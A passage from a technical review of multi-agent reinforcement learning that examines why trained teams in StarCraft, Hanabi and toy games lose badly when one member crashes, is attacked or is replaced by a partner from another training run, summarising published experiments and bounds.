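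For one of the two types of uncertainty set that Qu and colleagues use, the calculation also reduces to multiplying the discount factor by $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the amount of uncertainty. The team then places less weight on the future in general, which isn't specific to what any one teammate might do. Qu and colleagues leave sets defined separately for each agent to future work.

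## What training data show about a teammate that deviates

Qu and colleagues' robust training guards against changes in the environment, but not in the teammates. A single agent can't easily tell the two apart, because what happens after it acts depends partly on its teammates. How it responds to a deviation therefore depends on what it learned from the training data about how teammates behave.

### The environment as one agent experiences it

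Take the transition probabilities $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ and fix the policies of everyone except agent $i$. If those policies depend only on the state, averaging over the teammates' actions gives the probabilities that agent $i$ faces:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T\big(s, (a_i, a_{-i}), s'\big)$$

The same averaging gives the expected reward. When teammates act on their own histories, the formula is longer because agent $i$ must also average over what they may have observed. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, describe independent learners as agents that treat their teammates as part of the environment, which here is $P_i$.

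If teammate $j$ switches from $\pi_j$ to $\tilde{\pi}_j$, $T$ stays the same, because the table weighs what it did before and the motors work the same way. But $P_i$ changes, because one of the policies in the sum has changed. In the lifting game with the original partner, a robot that lifts sees the table rise level 95 percent of the time and tip 5 percent of the time. If the partner stops for good, the table tips every time the robot lifts. The dynamics have changed for that robot, since the same action in the same state now has a different result.

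The probability of any outcome under $P_i$ can change by at most $d$, the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. In the lifting game, $d$ is 0.95, and the chance of a tipped table rises by exactly that much.

A deviation also changes which states the team visits later. When a member first deviates, the team is usually still in a state that training covered. The others respond as trained, and the result may be a state that training didn't cover, such as a table tilted at 40 degrees. A poor response there can take the team even further from the states it trained on.

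In supervised learning, where a model learns to match inputs to correct answers, new inputs alone are the milder problem because the correct answer for each input stays the same and the model only lacks examples. Changed dynamics can alter the correct answer. Lifting, which used to be right when the table was on the floor, is now wrong in that same state.

### Three explanations that predict different things

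The simplest explanation for a collapse is that the deviation leads to states the agent rarely or never saw in training, and that it would respond well if it had practiced in them. Even in small problems, training can leave many states rarely or never visited. Atif and Atif trained two predators and two prey for 200,000 episodes on grids of two sizes. The smaller grid has about 280,000 possible states, and the agents visited nearly all of them many times. The larger grid, only eight cells by eight, has 11.3 million, and the agents reached about half, most of those only once or twice. If thin coverage is the cause, training the same team from a wider range of starting states should recover most of the lost performance, even if no agent meets a new partner.

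Alternatively, the agent may know the state well but expect the wrong response from its teammate. The two robots from different training runs collide at the pillar for this reason. Training from more starting positions would not help them, because each would practice every new position with a partner that shares its convention. Practice with partners that behave differently should help, as should a way to find out what this partner does before committing. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes in a cooking game.

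The third possibility is that someone chose the deviation because it exploits the team's weaknesses. A hostile member can use either mechanism, by steering its teammates into unfamiliar states or by acting against their expectations in familiar ones. This hypothesis concerns how the deviation was selected, and it predicts that a random deviation of the same size should do much less harm.

Coverage of joint actions matters as well as coverage of states. On Atif and Atif's larger grid, the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action, even in states they had visited. An agent may have been in a state many times and still have no data on what happens there when its teammate does something unusual.

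### Exploration noise has no memory

Training does contain unusual behavior, because agents have to explore. In the QMIX implementation that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) released with *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), each agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at every time step and otherwise takes the action with the highest individual value. The random draws are independent across agents and time steps. The value of $\varepsilon$ falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps and stays there for the rest of training. Agents do not explore during tests.

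The teammates of an exploring agent therefore see frequent but very short deviations. In a team of five with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at least one agent acts at random in 23 percent of time steps, and each agent's run of random actions lasts 1.05 steps on average. Methods such as MAPPO instead explore by sampling each action from the policy's own probabilities, but they also draw a new sample at every step.

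Mahajan and colleagues point out that QMIX's way of exploring rules out committed exploration, in which agents follow a precise sequence of unusual actions to reach something new. This is a known weakness when a team has to discover a good strategy. It also prevents agents from seeing a teammate persist in a fault during training.

Early training also gives agents no practice at compensating for the loss of one member of a competent team. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, an agent with two actions will choose the same one ten times in a row about once in 500 tries, but its teammates are acting at random too. Newer episodes soon replace these in the buffer QMIX learns from, which holds only the 5,000 most recent.

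Training data can lack rare combinations of actions even when every agent has tried all its actions. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, give an example in which two agents each choose A twice and B twice over four rounds. If one plays A, B, A, B and the other plays B, A, B, A, they never choose the same action in the same round. In the lifting game, both robots stop in one round out of 400 on average, so there is a 37 percent chance that they never both stop in 400 rounds.

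In some environments, teams lose members as a normal part of training. In SMAC, a dead unit can do nothing for the rest of the episode, so a team trained there gets plenty of practice at fighting with fewer members. Samvelyan and colleagues note that agents can't tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight, so they must also get used to teammates that disappear. This practice may help when a unit drops out of the battle entirely. It is less clear whether it helps when a unit stays alive but stands still, because the enemy keeps shooting at it and its teammates still see it.

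### Ten rounds of the lifting game

Let the two robots play the lifting game ten times in a row, with the same payoffs as before, and let each see after every round what the other did. Two trained robots that lift every time score 100. The other returns depend on how quickly one robot adapts when its partner has stopped for good:

| Partner | Robot | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts every round | Lifts every round | 100 |
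| Stops every round | Lifts every round | −100 |
| Stops every round | Lifts once, then stops | 26 |
| Stops every round | Stops every round | 40 |

The best-response baseline is 40, so of the 200 points lost when the robot never adapts, 60 are unavoidable and 140 come from the failure to adapt. A robot that has to discover the fault by watching can score at most 26 if it begins by lifting, which is 14 points below the baseline because it doesn't know about the fault in advance.

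To score 26, the robot needs to have learned that one stop means more stops will follow. Suppose that in training its partner stops in 5 percent of rounds, independently each time. It then stops ten times running with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. (With two actions, half of all random draws pick lifting anyway, so a 5 percent chance of stopping corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With QMIX's usual 0.05, the figure is about 1 in 10 quadrillion.)

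The rarity of such episodes is the smaller problem. Even if training ran long enough to include them, they would not teach the robot to stop. The partner lifts in the next round with probability 0.95, whether it has just stopped once or nine times in a row. In these data, a stop therefore carries no information about the next round, and more data of the same kind would make the robot more certain of this. A robot that learns correctly from the data will keep lifting. One that stopped after every stop it saw would lose 18.3 points on average each time.

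What would change the lesson is a few episodes in which stops go together. Suppose a fraction $q$ of training episodes has a partner that stops in every round, and the rest have the usual partner. After $k$ stops in a row from the start, the odds that the partner has stopped for good are

$$\frac{q}{(1-q) \times 0.05^{k}}$$

Stopping becomes the better choice once the chance of a lift next round falls below 41 percent, the same threshold as in the single game. For the robot to switch after one stop, $q$ has to be about 6 percent. For it to switch after two stops, which gives a return of 12, one faulty episode in 300 is enough. The robot can't learn to switch in response to earlier stops from any amount of independent noise. These figures assume an ideal learner with memory, and a real network would probably need more examples.

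The game also shows that unfamiliar states and wrong expectations can be hard to tell apart. When the partner stops for good, nothing about the table is new, so for a robot that sees only the table, only the dynamics have changed. For a robot with memory, ten stops in a row is a history it never saw in training, which could be called poor coverage. Starting episodes from more varied positions would not fix this, because the missing coverage is of how partners behave over time.

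Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a task that can test this. In their Prediction Game, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other agents will do, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent observes the previous actions of its two neighbors. After training together, agents with memory scored 9.97. Agents with neither memory nor observations scored 9.23, because they only had to settle on fixed patterns of action and predict those.

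The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that cycled through their actions, repeating each for several steps. The agents with memory, which could observe their new partners, fell to 4.80, and the agents with neither memory nor observations fell to 4.62, a difference within the margin of error. We cannot tell from this result whether unfamiliar observations or wrong expectations caused the drop, since the new partners' actions may have been unusual as well as unexpected.

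It also does not show that the networks were incapable of adapting. When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch alongside two such partners, each starting every episode at a random point in its cycle, the agents with memory learned to work out the cycle and predict what came next. Agents without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed. The network design was the same as before, but this time the partners' behavior lasted long enough, and varied enough between episodes, to make watching them useful.

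### What bounds on small deviations can prove

Mathematical bounds are one way to ask how much harm a deviation can do without testing every possible case. Suppose a teammate's action differs from its usual one with probability $d$ at each step. It behaves as usual for all of $T$ steps with probability $(1-d)^T$, so an episode contains at least one difference with probability

$$1 - (1 - d)^T$$

A teammate that deviates with independent probability $d = 0.01$ at each step will deviate at least once in 63 percent of episodes of length $T = 100$.

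Until the first difference, an episode runs exactly as it would have with the original teammate. Only episodes with a difference can end differently, and each can change the return by no more than the gap between the best and worst possible returns. The average return can therefore change by at most that gap multiplied by the probability above.

The guarantee holds, but its limit is well above the actual loss. In the ten-round game, the best and worst possible scores differ by 200 points. If the partner stops in 1 percent of rounds, the limit is an average loss of 19 points, while the actual average loss is 2. The limit is this high because the formula allows for one stop ruining the entire episode, but in this game a stop only lowers the score by 20 points and play continues.

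For a completely different policy, $d$ is close to 1 and the formula allows a change of 200 points, which we already knew from the payoffs. A robot that never adapts does lose all 200 points with a partner that always stops. But a partner that lifts with its left arm instead of its right also differs at every step, and the robot may lose nothing. The bound can't distinguish these partners because $d$ measures how often actions differ, not whether the differences matter to the team. This limitation affects teammates with different habits and teammates from other training runs, because $d$ is large for both.

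Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more detailed bound of this kind for teams that must keep a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit $\kappa$. An attacker slightly distorts what $m$ of the agents observe, by at most $\delta$, and the rest of the team carries on as trained. The total discounted cost is then at most

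$$\kappa + 2m^2 \delta L c \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma m \delta L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L$ measures how strongly a policy reacts to a small change in its observation, $c$ bounds how much one agent's action can affect the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The product $m \delta L$ bounds how far the team's joint behavior can move. The other factor of $m$ appears because each of the $m$ agents can add to the cost.

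The two terms in the first pair of large brackets correspond to the two effects of a deviation. The first term covers changed actions in the states the team usually visits, and the second covers the team's gradual drift into other states. If the number of attacked agents doubles, the first part of the added cost grows fourfold and the second eightfold.

With a discount factor of 0.99, as in Samvelyan and colleagues' implementation, and one attacked agent whose action probabilities move by 1 percent, the bound allows an added cost of about $590c$. If $c$ is also the highest cost the team can incur in a single step, the total discounted cost can never exceed $100c$. The bound drops below that ceiling only when the action probabilities move by less than about 0.3 percent. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing how harm grows with the number of attacked agents than for predicting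 how large it will be. It also assumes that a small distortion produces a small change in behavior, which need not hold when an attacker controls a member outright or a motor fails.

### Rehearsed sequences on SMAC

The ten-round game doesn't show whether trained teams pay attention to their teammates at all. On SMAC, they often don't have to. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained SMAC agents that received only the current time step and a label identifying the agent. Such policies are called open-loop because nothing that happens in the battle can influence what they do. The algorithms still had access to the full state during training, as usual, but the agents saw neither teammates nor enemies.

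With MAPPO, these agents did as well on four maps as agents that received the normal observations. On others they did clearly worse but still won often. With QMIX, they also did well on a map where the MAPPO version had learned nothing. At least one version learned a good policy on all but four of SMAC's 14 maps.

This is possible because each SMAC map always begins with the same units in the same places, and little in the battle is random. If the start and the transitions are fully predictable, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any policy, and each agent can use its label to pick out its own actions. Agent 3 might learn in training to move left at step 12 and fire at a certain enemy from step 20. That timing worked partly because agents 1 and 2 were in their usual places, but an open-loop agent will keep to it even if agent 1 has broken down.

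The experiment shows that many maps can be won without observations, but it doesn't prove that ordinary agents, which do receive them, ignore their teammates. To get closer to the ordinary case, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the team values of normally trained QMIX teams from the time step alone. The error was between 5 and 10 percent of the average value for most of an episode, and about 15 percent at its peak. The agents could be rehearsing a fixed sequence, but a simpler explanation is that battles may unfold so similarly that the time step reveals most of what the agents would have observed. Either way, the training data contain few cases in which a teammate is not where it should be at a given step, so the agents have little reason to learn a response.

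*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory across a wider set of 37 scenarios. Memory improved the return in only 16. In the other 21, agents gained nothing measurable from remembering what their teammates had done earlier, although the networks' choices depended on the past to some degree in every scenario.

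Memory helped on all nine SMAC maps in that study, which used SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. Samvelyan and colleagues had also found memory crucial on one of the harder original maps, where three units must lead five enemies around while staying out of reach. Agents may use memory there to keep track of enemies and teammates, which would count against a simple rehearsal explanation. But a network with memory can also count time steps, which is all that a rehearsed sequence requires, so a gain from memory doesn't tell us whether the agents learned to track other units or to rehearse a sequence.

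Agents that rely more on rehearsed behavior than on their observations are harder to mislead with bad sensor data. When Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations in two simple movement tasks, the return fell more in the task where the agents' actions depended more on what they observed. The researchers also warn that agents that depend little on their observations may be brittle when their teammates' behavior changes, although they did not test this.

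Ellis and colleagues created SMACv2 as a remedy. It randomizes unit types and starting positions for every battle, and the open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Agents must now use what they observe to win. But their teammates are still the ones they train with, following the same policies from different starting positions. In terms of the three explanations, SMACv2 exposes agents to many more states but does not change what they expect of one another.

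## Experiments that corrupt or replace one member of a trained team

To measure directly how much a deviating teammate lowers a team's score, experimenters can finish training, freeze all the policies, and then change how one member behaves. The other members keep the policies they had when the team scored well. The drop in score can have three parts: the work the changed member no longer does, the harm it causes directly, and the points its teammates lose by responding badly. Only the last part is a failure to adapt, and few experiments separate it from the other two.

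### One misinformed Stalker

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the first such experiments. They used QMIX to train five agents on a SMAC map where both sides have two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. They then altered the observations of one Stalker, without changing its policy or the observations of its four teammates. The team's win rate fell from 98.9 percent to zero, and its average return fell from 20, the maximum, to 9.4.

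The return fell only by half because SMAC also gives points for damage and kills, so a team can lose every battle and still earn a good part of the reward. When the sides are equal, even a moderate weakness can take a team from winning almost every battle to losing almost every one. The return is therefore a better measure than the win rate of how much the team's play worsened.

The researchers also took direct control of the Stalker's actions and ran 500 battles with each of several ways of choosing them:

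| How the Stalker's actions were chosen | Average return | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| By its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value at each step | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest individual value at each step | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By a policy trained to reduce the team's return | 9.39 | 0% |

The team lost 8.9 points when one member acted randomly and 10.6 points with the trained saboteur. The saboteur's skill in finding weaknesses therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the 10.6-point loss, which is evidence against the idea that the collapse depends mainly on a deviation chosen to exploit the team.

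A Stalker that always took its lowest-value action walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, even after its team had lost. This is close to having an inactive member, and the team's performance fell by 9.5 points. A Stalker that acted randomly did slightly less harm, perhaps because it sometimes hit an enemy or drew fire away from the others.

Four units may be too few to beat five. Lin and colleagues did not train four agents to fight without the fifth, so they had no best-response baseline for measuring how much of the loss was avoidable.

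The experiment also illustrates a weakness of learned team values. The researchers note that QMIX's mixing network predicts the reward poorly when an agent misbehaves. QMIX's values assume that every agent will cooperate from the next step on, so an attacker that relies on them doesn't account for what it could gain by continuing the sabotage. This may be why the attacker with its own training did more damage.

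### Ten Marines against eleven

A better test of adaptation needs a battle that the remaining agents could win. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, come close to providing one. Their testing framework, MARLSafe, replaces one member of a frozen team with a "traitor" trained to make the team lose. The traitor receives only its own observations. They tested QMIX and MAPPO on the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, and on one with eleven Marines, which are light ranged infantry, on each side. Each result comes from 32 battles:

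| Team | Algorithm | Win rate without traitor | Win rate with traitor | Enemies killed with traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | QMIX | 97% | 0% | 1.3 |
| 5 against 5 | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 2.1 |
| 11 against 11 | QMIX | 100% | 6% | 4.8 |
| 11 against 11 | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 6.3 |

The traitor hid behind the team while the others attacked, so on the larger map ten Marines fought eleven. It moved forward only after its teammates had died, and the enemy then killed it too.

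Guo and colleagues point out that teams trained with ten Marines beat teams of eleven almost every time on a standard SMAC map. Losing one Marine's firepower therefore can't explain the defeats. If the traitor did little more than hide, its ten teammates could have won nearly every battle by playing like a well-trained team of ten, and they lost almost entirely because they failed to adapt.

This is good evidence, although the comparison isn't exact. The successful team of ten had trained as ten and had no traitor nearby. A traitor might also do harm by blocking a path or changing where the enemy goes, which would lower the best return the others could get. A team trained alongside this particular traitor would have provided the missing baseline.

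The researchers attribute the defeats to the traitor's influence on its teammates' decisions, but the other ten Marines may have lost simply because they fought as if they still had an eleventh. Units die during SMAC training, but usually after the enemy has taken damage too, so these teams would rarely have faced eleven healthy enemies with only ten Marines. Removing the traitor from the map at the start would test this. If the ten still lost, the traitor's influence would not be needed to explain the defeats.

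### When teammates follow the wrong lead

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a deviator can cause its teammates to act badly. They trained an attacker with extra reward for steering its teammates toward harmful actions and compared it with attackers that lacked this reward. All the teams had trained with MAPPO, and their policies were frozen.

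The new attacker did the most damage in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. When the researchers removed parts of the extra reward in two of the tasks, the attack became weaker, so some of the harm probably came from changes in what the teammates did.

In replays of ten Marines fighting eleven enemies, some Marines took a longer route, so the team arrived in two groups and the first had to face the whole enemy force. The Marines also fired at different targets, whereas a trained team normally concentrates its fire and kills enemies one at a time. The replays illustrate how a battle was lost, but not how often battles were lost this way.

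Strong dependence between agents does not by itself make an attack effective. An attacker rewarded for mutual information, a measure of how well one agent's actions predict another's, often did worse than an attacker without that reward. Mutual information also rises when the attacker adjusts to its teammates, which does not disrupt them.

Li and colleagues also tested ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. They made one robot hostile and tried each attack ten times in the real world. Under all four of the older attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. The attack score was based on the distances between all ten robots, so it rose because the hostile robot had left. The other nine showed no sign of failing to adapt.

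With the new attack, one robot joined the hostile one instead of the main group. The attack score averaged 5.43 higher than under the strongest older attack, a statistically significant difference. Still, the other eight robots gathered normally, so a centrally trained team doesn't always collapse when one member turns hostile. Gathering may be harder to disrupt than combat because a robot can usually still approach the main group when one member leaves.

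Results from six of the simulated tasks are harder to interpret. In these tasks, several agents control different joints of one body, which has to move forward as fast as possible. A hostile agent can slow the whole body directly, and the other agents may be unable to compensate. A drop in speed therefore doesn't show that the others responded badly unless it is compared with the speed they could have reached with their best response.

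### Members that crash

Disabling one member can show whether its teammates can take over its work, without the added complication of sabotage. In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) first studied this in a simple grid world where two agents had to touch two buttons within 20 steps. Each agent knew only its own position, and the game ended as soon as they had touched both.

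With QMIX, each agent learned to take the shortest route to the nearest button. When the researchers kept one agent still for the whole game, the other touched its own button and then wandered around. A second team, trained with crashes, did better because its working agent touched the first button and then went on to the second.

The working agent could not observe the crash, but if the game was still running several steps after it touched its button, it had good reason to go to the other button. In normal training, its partner would usually have finished the game by then, so the agent had little reason to learn what to do next.

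This is a clear failure to adapt, because the agent trained with crashes completed the task under the same conditions. Pressing the second button would have added at least five points to the return. However, this is one small task with fixed starting positions, and the wandering could come from lack of practice in that situation or from an expectation that the partner would do its part.

On SMAC, Zhao and colleagues gave each unit an independent 1, 5 or 10 percent chance of crashing, which made it act at random for the whole battle. They compared ordinary QMIX teams with teams whose training included crashes at a rate that rose or fell with the team's success. They trained five teams for each setting and tested each in 128 battles.

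The published win rates combine battles with and without crashes. If each of $n$ units crashes with probability $\alpha$, the win rate is approximately

$$W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^n\, w_0 + \big[1-(1-\alpha)^n\big]\, w_1$$

where $w_0$ is the win rate when no unit crashes and $w_1$ is the win rate when at least one does. Solving this with the results for crash rates of 1 and 10 percent gives these estimates:

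| Battle | Ordinary team, no crash | Ordinary team, crash | Crash-trained team, no crash | Crash-trained team, crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 68% | 26% | 90% | 51% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 92% | 7% | 94% | 20% |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 98% | 52% | 96% | 70% |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 92% | 51% | 97% | 52% |

The estimates treat all battles with crashes alike, whether one unit crashed or several. They still predict the results at a 5 percent crash rate to within three percentage points.

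The Marines results are the clearest evidence of a failure to adapt. Ordinary teams and teams trained with crashes did about equally well when no agent crashed, but the crash-trained teams won 18 percentage points more often after a crash. Ordinary teams could therefore have avoided some of their defeats by responding differently, and the best possible response may win even more often than the crash-trained teams did.

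Results in the other battles were more mixed. Training with crashes helped three Stalkers do much better both when one crashed and when none did, so most of the gain may have come from better play in general. With eight Stalkers, the estimated win rate after a crash hardly changed. In the evenly matched battle, crash training raised it from 7 to only 20 percent, and results varied so much between training runs that even this difference is uncertain. Much of the drop in win rate after a crash in that battle may be unavoidable.

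Replays suggest that a unit that acts randomly can also disrupt its teammates. In one battle, a Marine's random movements kept a nearby teammate from acting sensibly. In another, ordinary Stalkers kept shooting, which had been enough to win with a full team. Crash-trained Stalkers instead split up, and some drew the Zealots away while the others concentrated their fire on the enemy Stalkers.

### Less access and larger teams

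Many of the early attacks require access that a real attacker might not have. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that can't inspect the agents' networks and can only alter their observations once the team is deployed. The attacker alters one agent's observations at a time but can switch to a different agent at every step.

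This attack reduced the win rate of QMIX teams from 100 percent to zero on two SMAC maps and in two football tasks. However, switching between agents is different from a lasting deviation by one member. The researchers also repeated the attacks of Lin and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, which target the same agent throughout. Those results are more relevant here:

| SMAC team | Win rate without attack | One member's observations altered | One member's actions controlled | Altered agent can change at each step |
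|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 100% | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| 9 mixed units | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 24 mixed units | 100% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 27 Marines | 94% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

The larger teams kept more of their wins under all three attacks. This fits the idea that spare members make a team less dependent on any one of them, though the maps also differ in unit types and enemy strength. The researchers were comparing older attacks with their own, so they may have tuned the older ones less carefully.

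Even the large teams lost more than one member's share of the return. Taking control of one of 27 Marines, less than 4 percent of the team, reduced the average return by almost a fifth, from 19.24 to 15.68. Part of the drop is the bonus the team loses when it fails to win, but the rest still seems too large to be only the missing Marine's contribution. Confirming this would require a baseline in which the other 26 are trained to fight without the 27th, which Chen and colleagues don't include.

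An attacker may need even less information. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) tested one attack that reads and alters observations but never sees actions, and another that alters observations without reading them. Both are designed to give agents conflicting information, so that two agents chasing the same target might see it in different places. Both substantially reduced returns in many of 22 tasks.

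These results provide little evidence about a single deviating member, because most tests altered every agent's observations. The attack that could read observations remained strong when it targeted at least half the team. In one task with three agents, choosing targets carefully instead of at random reduced the return by up to 58 more percentage points when the attack altered two agents' observations, but by less than 4 more when it altered only one agent's.

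That task also shows why the baseline matters. The three agents can collect food only if they all act at the same time. If one never took part, the return would be zero however well the other two adapted, so the apparent collapse would not be a failure to adapt.

### Several deviators at once

More deviators do more harm, partly because fewer members are left to do the team's work. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) placed two to four hostile members in frozen MAPPO teams on four SMAC maps. The hostile members shared their observations with one another in some tests and acted alone in others.

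Collusion made less difference than the number of attackers. The attackers' own reward, which rises as the team does worse, was the measure of damage. With eight Marines, two colluding attackers scored 13.68, compared with 13.29 for the best pair acting independently. Four colluding attackers scored 17.07, compared with 16.86 without collusion. Across all the maps, sharing observations improved on the strongest independent attack by at most 6.5 percent.

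When four of eight Marines change sides, the team loses half its force even if those four only hide. Niu and colleagues don't report the team's win rate or a best-response baseline, so we can't tell from the rise in damage whether the loyal Marines also coordinated worse.

In one version, the colluding attackers followed their normal policies except at moments when an attack was likely to be especially useful. Two such attackers still scored 13.44 in the eight-Marine battle. On two other maps, attacks at chosen moments did more damage than attacks at random moments with about the same overall frequency. The frequency of unusual actions is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do, which is consistent with the loose bounds on small deviations described earlier.

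### The controls that are missing

Changing one member's behavior can make a team that almost always wins lose almost always, even when the other members' policies stay the same. This happened with both QMIX and MAPPO, and in a team of five, random actions by one member were enough to cause it. The result also depends on the task, as shown by the robots that continued to gather.

It is less clear how much of the loss the teammates could have avoided. Zhao and colleagues provide a partial best-response baseline by training teams with crashes, and Guo and colleagues make a useful comparison with a team of ten. The other five studies have no such baseline, so their results are compatible with a failure to adapt but can't demonstrate one.

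None of the experiments identifies the cause. All the teams had centralized training, so there is no comparison with agents that learned separately. In at least two of the studies, the agents also shared one network, which could have made them vulnerable in similar ways. A hostile or broken member also stops doing its share of the work, acts unlike the partner its teammates trained with, and may lead them into unfamiliar states, all at the same time. If the team also failed with a skilled, cooperative partner from another training run, missing work and sabotage could not be the explanation.

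## Experiments that pair separately trained agents

Cross-play tests a team with exactly such a partner, usually from a run that differed in little more than the random numbers it started from. The design also comes with a best-response baseline, which most of the attack experiments lacked. Suppose an agent from run $A$ joins a partner from run $B$. We already know one policy that does well with that partner, namely the one its old teammate used. The baseline is therefore at least as high as run $B$'s self-play score:

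$$\max_{\pi'_1} J(\pi'_1, \pi_2^B) \;\ge\; J(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^B)$$

If the two runs have equal self-play scores, the whole cross-play gap is a failure to adapt, assuming the agent knows its partner's convention from the start. An agent that has to learn the convention during the game may lose points first, and in a game with a single decision it has no chance to learn it.

### How a hint gets a private meaning

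Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order in each of five colors, and the third wrong card ends the game. Players have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one color or one rank.

Under the rules, a yellow hint identifies only which of the partner's cards are yellow, but training can add a second meaning. Early in training, one agent may happen to play its newest card slightly more often after a yellow hint than after other hints. Its partner can see that card, and the team scores slightly more when the partner hints yellow while the card is playable, so training reinforces that habit. Playing the newest card after a yellow hint then succeeds more often, and training reinforces that too. Eventually both agents depend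 on a code in which a yellow hint also means "play your newest card." In another run, the first accidental tendency may involve red, and the same process produces a different code that works just as well.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, cite Hanabi agents that hinted red or yellow to tell a partner that its newest card was playable. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found two agents from separate training runs that used the same color hint in conflicting ways. One gave the hint to make its partner discard its first card, while the other took it as an instruction to play its second card. Both agents had given and received that hint many times, so the situation was not unusual for either of them.

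### The early evidence, 2017 to 2020

The basic finding is almost a decade old. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents several times from different random numbers and tried every combination of partners. They arranged the returns in a square table, with the original pairs on the diagonal and the mixed pairs everywhere else. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the proportional loss is

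$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" (2017) uses the term joint-policy correlation for the effect that makes agents score worse with partners from other training runs. Each agent had its own network and learned independently. In a game of laser tag on a small map, pairs from the same training run earned 30.44 points per episode and pairs from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2 percent. On a larger map, where agents could see less of the action, the loss was 71.7 percent.

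Laser tag is an odd test of teamwork because agents earn points by tagging each other. The total score falls when agents from different runs tag each other less often, which could mean they hunt worse or dodge better. The result shows that the agents' behavior depended on their training partner, but not that a team broke down. In a task where both agents earned a point only once both had reached their destinations, mixed pairs scored just 2.2 percent less than pairs trained together. In a task where agents collected apples, they scored 0.3 percent less. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these two tasks need little coordination.

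They also trained agents against a mixture of earlier policies instead of one partner that learned alongside them. This reduced the laser tag losses to 5.5 percent on the small map and 15.0 percent on the larger map, but pairs that had trained together scored about 7 percent lower.

Hu and colleagues moved the question to purely cooperative games. In the simplest one, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1.0 with their training partner, but they rarely match an agent from another run. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so two strangers who pick among them at random score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play doesn't lead agents to it because training partners score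 more by matching on any of the other nine.

Their remedy, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game, meaning the ways of relabeling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, the five colors are interchangeable. During training, other-play gives each agent a randomly relabeled version of the game and looks for the policy that does best on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

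Here $\phi$ is a random relabeling of the colors. The agents cannot develop a code such as "yellow means play your newest card" because the partner sees yellow as a different color from game to game.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods and paired them within each method:

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
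| Basic with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With the extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

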